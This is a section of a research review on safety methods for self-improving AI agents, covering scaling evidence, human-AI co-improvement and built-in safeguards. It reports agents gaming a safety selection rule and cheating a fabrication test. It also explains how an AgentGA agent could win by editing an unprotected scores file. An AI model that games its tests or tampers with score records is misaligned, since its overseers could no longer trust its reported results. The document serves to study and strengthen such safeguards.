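### From easy tasks to hard ones

Some findings hold across different systems. The coding agents showed the same broad patterns with four search methods, two programming languages and five language models. Kumar and colleagues used a small model partly because larger ones had done no better in early trials. But the coding runs all lasted 100 steps, so they show that a finding can hold when the model changes, but not whether it would hold in a much longer or more ambitious search.

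The clearest evidence against relying on small systems comes from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026). Its search writes code that decides what an agent can observe and what earns it a reward. The researchers ran the search five times on tasks of three difficulties:

| Task | Agents' success rate in the five runs |
|---|---|
| Easy | 97% to 100% |
| Medium | 87% to 100% |
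| Hard | 76%, 69%, and three below 10% |

The search was reliable on the easy and medium tasks, but the same method became very unreliable on the hard one. Someone who had tried only the easier tasks would have missed this, so good control over a small search is weak evidence of control over a large one.

A safeguard's failure in a small system is usually more informative than its success, because a stronger system will probably be at least as good at getting around it. The exceptions are failures caused by a weak agent's incompetence, which a better model might not repeat. Researchers could learn more by running the same experiment at several system sizes and writing down what they expect at the next size before testing it. If their predictions kept failing, they would know not to extend them to frontier systems.

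### Research with people kept in

Safety researchers could also try to change the goal of self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, both then at Meta, argue that developers should build AI to do research with people rather than on its own. They call this co-improvement. Developers would create benchmarks for skills such as choosing problems, planning experiments and analyzing errors, then train models to do better on them, as they already do with coding. People and AI would also work together on safety methods and on the values that models should follow.

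Weston and Foerster expect AI research done jointly by people and AI to be faster and safer than AI improving itself alone. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people who take part in each step can redirect the work. Anthropic found that its models often improved on its researchers' bad decisions but seldom on their good ones, which gives some support to the idea that people and AI have different strengths. A person and a model could therefore do better together than either would alone, provided the person could tell which of the model's suggestions to accept.

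The main objection is about speed. Weston and Foerster want to "accelerate AI research", including the search for the next big change in how people build AI. They expect the result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself, which is also the goal of the rival approach. If they are right about the speed, a safety researcher who helps will bring that system closer. Competing labs will have less reason to keep people involved if they are wrong. They reply that people would have more opportunities to guide the process. That could be worth reaching superintelligence somewhat sooner, but the paper reports no experiment showing how much guidance people could provide.

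Their hope that greater ability will make models safer is also doubtful for jailbreaks, the example they choose. They write that jailbreaks work because models don't "understand" what is happening to them, but in the *Safetywashing* study, more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting human-written jailbreaks.

Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, so people engaged in co-improvement could end up approving work they can't judge. A safety researcher could test for this now by planting errors in an AI's experimental results and measuring how many its human partners catch. Repeating the test with stronger models, whose errors would be subtler, would show whether people were losing the ability to steer. The results would be valuable even to someone who thought co-improvement was a mistake, and the test wouldn't require training a better research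 assistant.

### Building under conditions

A researcher who does build a self-improving system can refuse to run it without safeguards. Sheth and colleagues suggest several, though they don't test them. A search could penalize results that differ too much from what people have already checked. It could have a complexity budget that keeps its products simple enough for people to understand. It could follow fixed rules that no discovery would justify breaking.

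*AgentBreeder* put safety into the rule that decides which agents to copy, and showed that a search can game such a rule unless builders keep a separate test that the search doesn't use. A limit on novelty would have a different weakness, because a small change can be dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed only two modifications to produce the agent that cheated its fabrication test.

Builders have also tried to make part of the system impossible to modify, but they can protect the wrong part. *AgentGA* computes a hash, a short code that changes if a file changes, for each file that defines its rules. An agent whose files don't match can't take part in selection. The file that records the agents' scores has no such check and remains writable, and the system never reruns a solution to confirm its score, so an agent could in principle win by editing that file. Rerunning the best solutions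 in a separate environment would fix this with a modest amount of extra computation.

A deeper objection is that fixed parts may work less well as the agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that loops designed by people rest on assumptions about the agent that stop being true. In one case they cite, improvement stalled as agents got better at producing answers than at checking them. Liu and van der Schaar want agents to take over more of the planning and evaluation of their own learning, though they call for human oversight that keeps pace with the agents.

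This gives builders a practical reason to remove the protection just when the system is becoming more capable. But even if the agent can't change a part, people can still revise it between runs. They would have to anyway, because a safety test can go out of date as the system evolves, as Sheth and colleagues point out. This arrangement suits small systems well, but it will become harder to maintain if people can no longer tell whether a revision is an improvement.

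Nearly every builder limits the size of a run, usually to save money. A limit meant for safety would depend on how much people can review. For example, a team that insisted on reading every change might have stopped the run in *Group-Evolving Agents* well before it produced its best agent, which took thousands of lines of added code. But tighter limits make an experiment less like the systems people worry about. A researcher could raise the limit in stages, moving to the next only after explaining what happened in the last.

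The researcher could also decide beforehand when to stop the project. For instance, SE-Agent's decline would have triggered a rule to stop if an agent refused fewer than 95% of harmful requests. But Ferguson and Ofria's replays show that a trait can become likely before any agent displays it, so in a small system it would be better to also fork the search at intervals and stop if too many of the copies later failed a safety test.

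A university group would find a stopping rule easier to keep than Anthropic did, because it would lose a paper rather than its position in a race. For the same reason, the group keeping its rule would be weak evidence that a frontier lab would stop. A frontier lab could still use the group's methods, such as the measurement that gave the earliest warning.

Nobody has measured the spillover or influence of these options, so the last two columns below are judgments:

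| Option | What it can teach | Likely spillover | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forking small searches | How much depends on chance, and whether trouble is predictable before it appears | Low | Low, unless labs adopt replays as a safety check |
| Tests with forbidden cells | Whether a search can avoid dangerous results without first finding them | Low to moderate, since better steering also makes a search more useful | Moderate if it becomes a standard benchmark |
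| A second simulator or hidden tests | Whether an improvement is real or an artifact of the test | Moderate, since reliable agents are more useful | Moderate, since companies want reliable agents too |
| Co-improvement | Whether people can still catch errors as AI gets better | High | High if a frontier lab adopts it |
| Building under conditions | Which safeguards hold when a search is optimizing against them | Low for toy systems, high for general self-improving agents | Moderate for cheap safeguards, low for costly ones |
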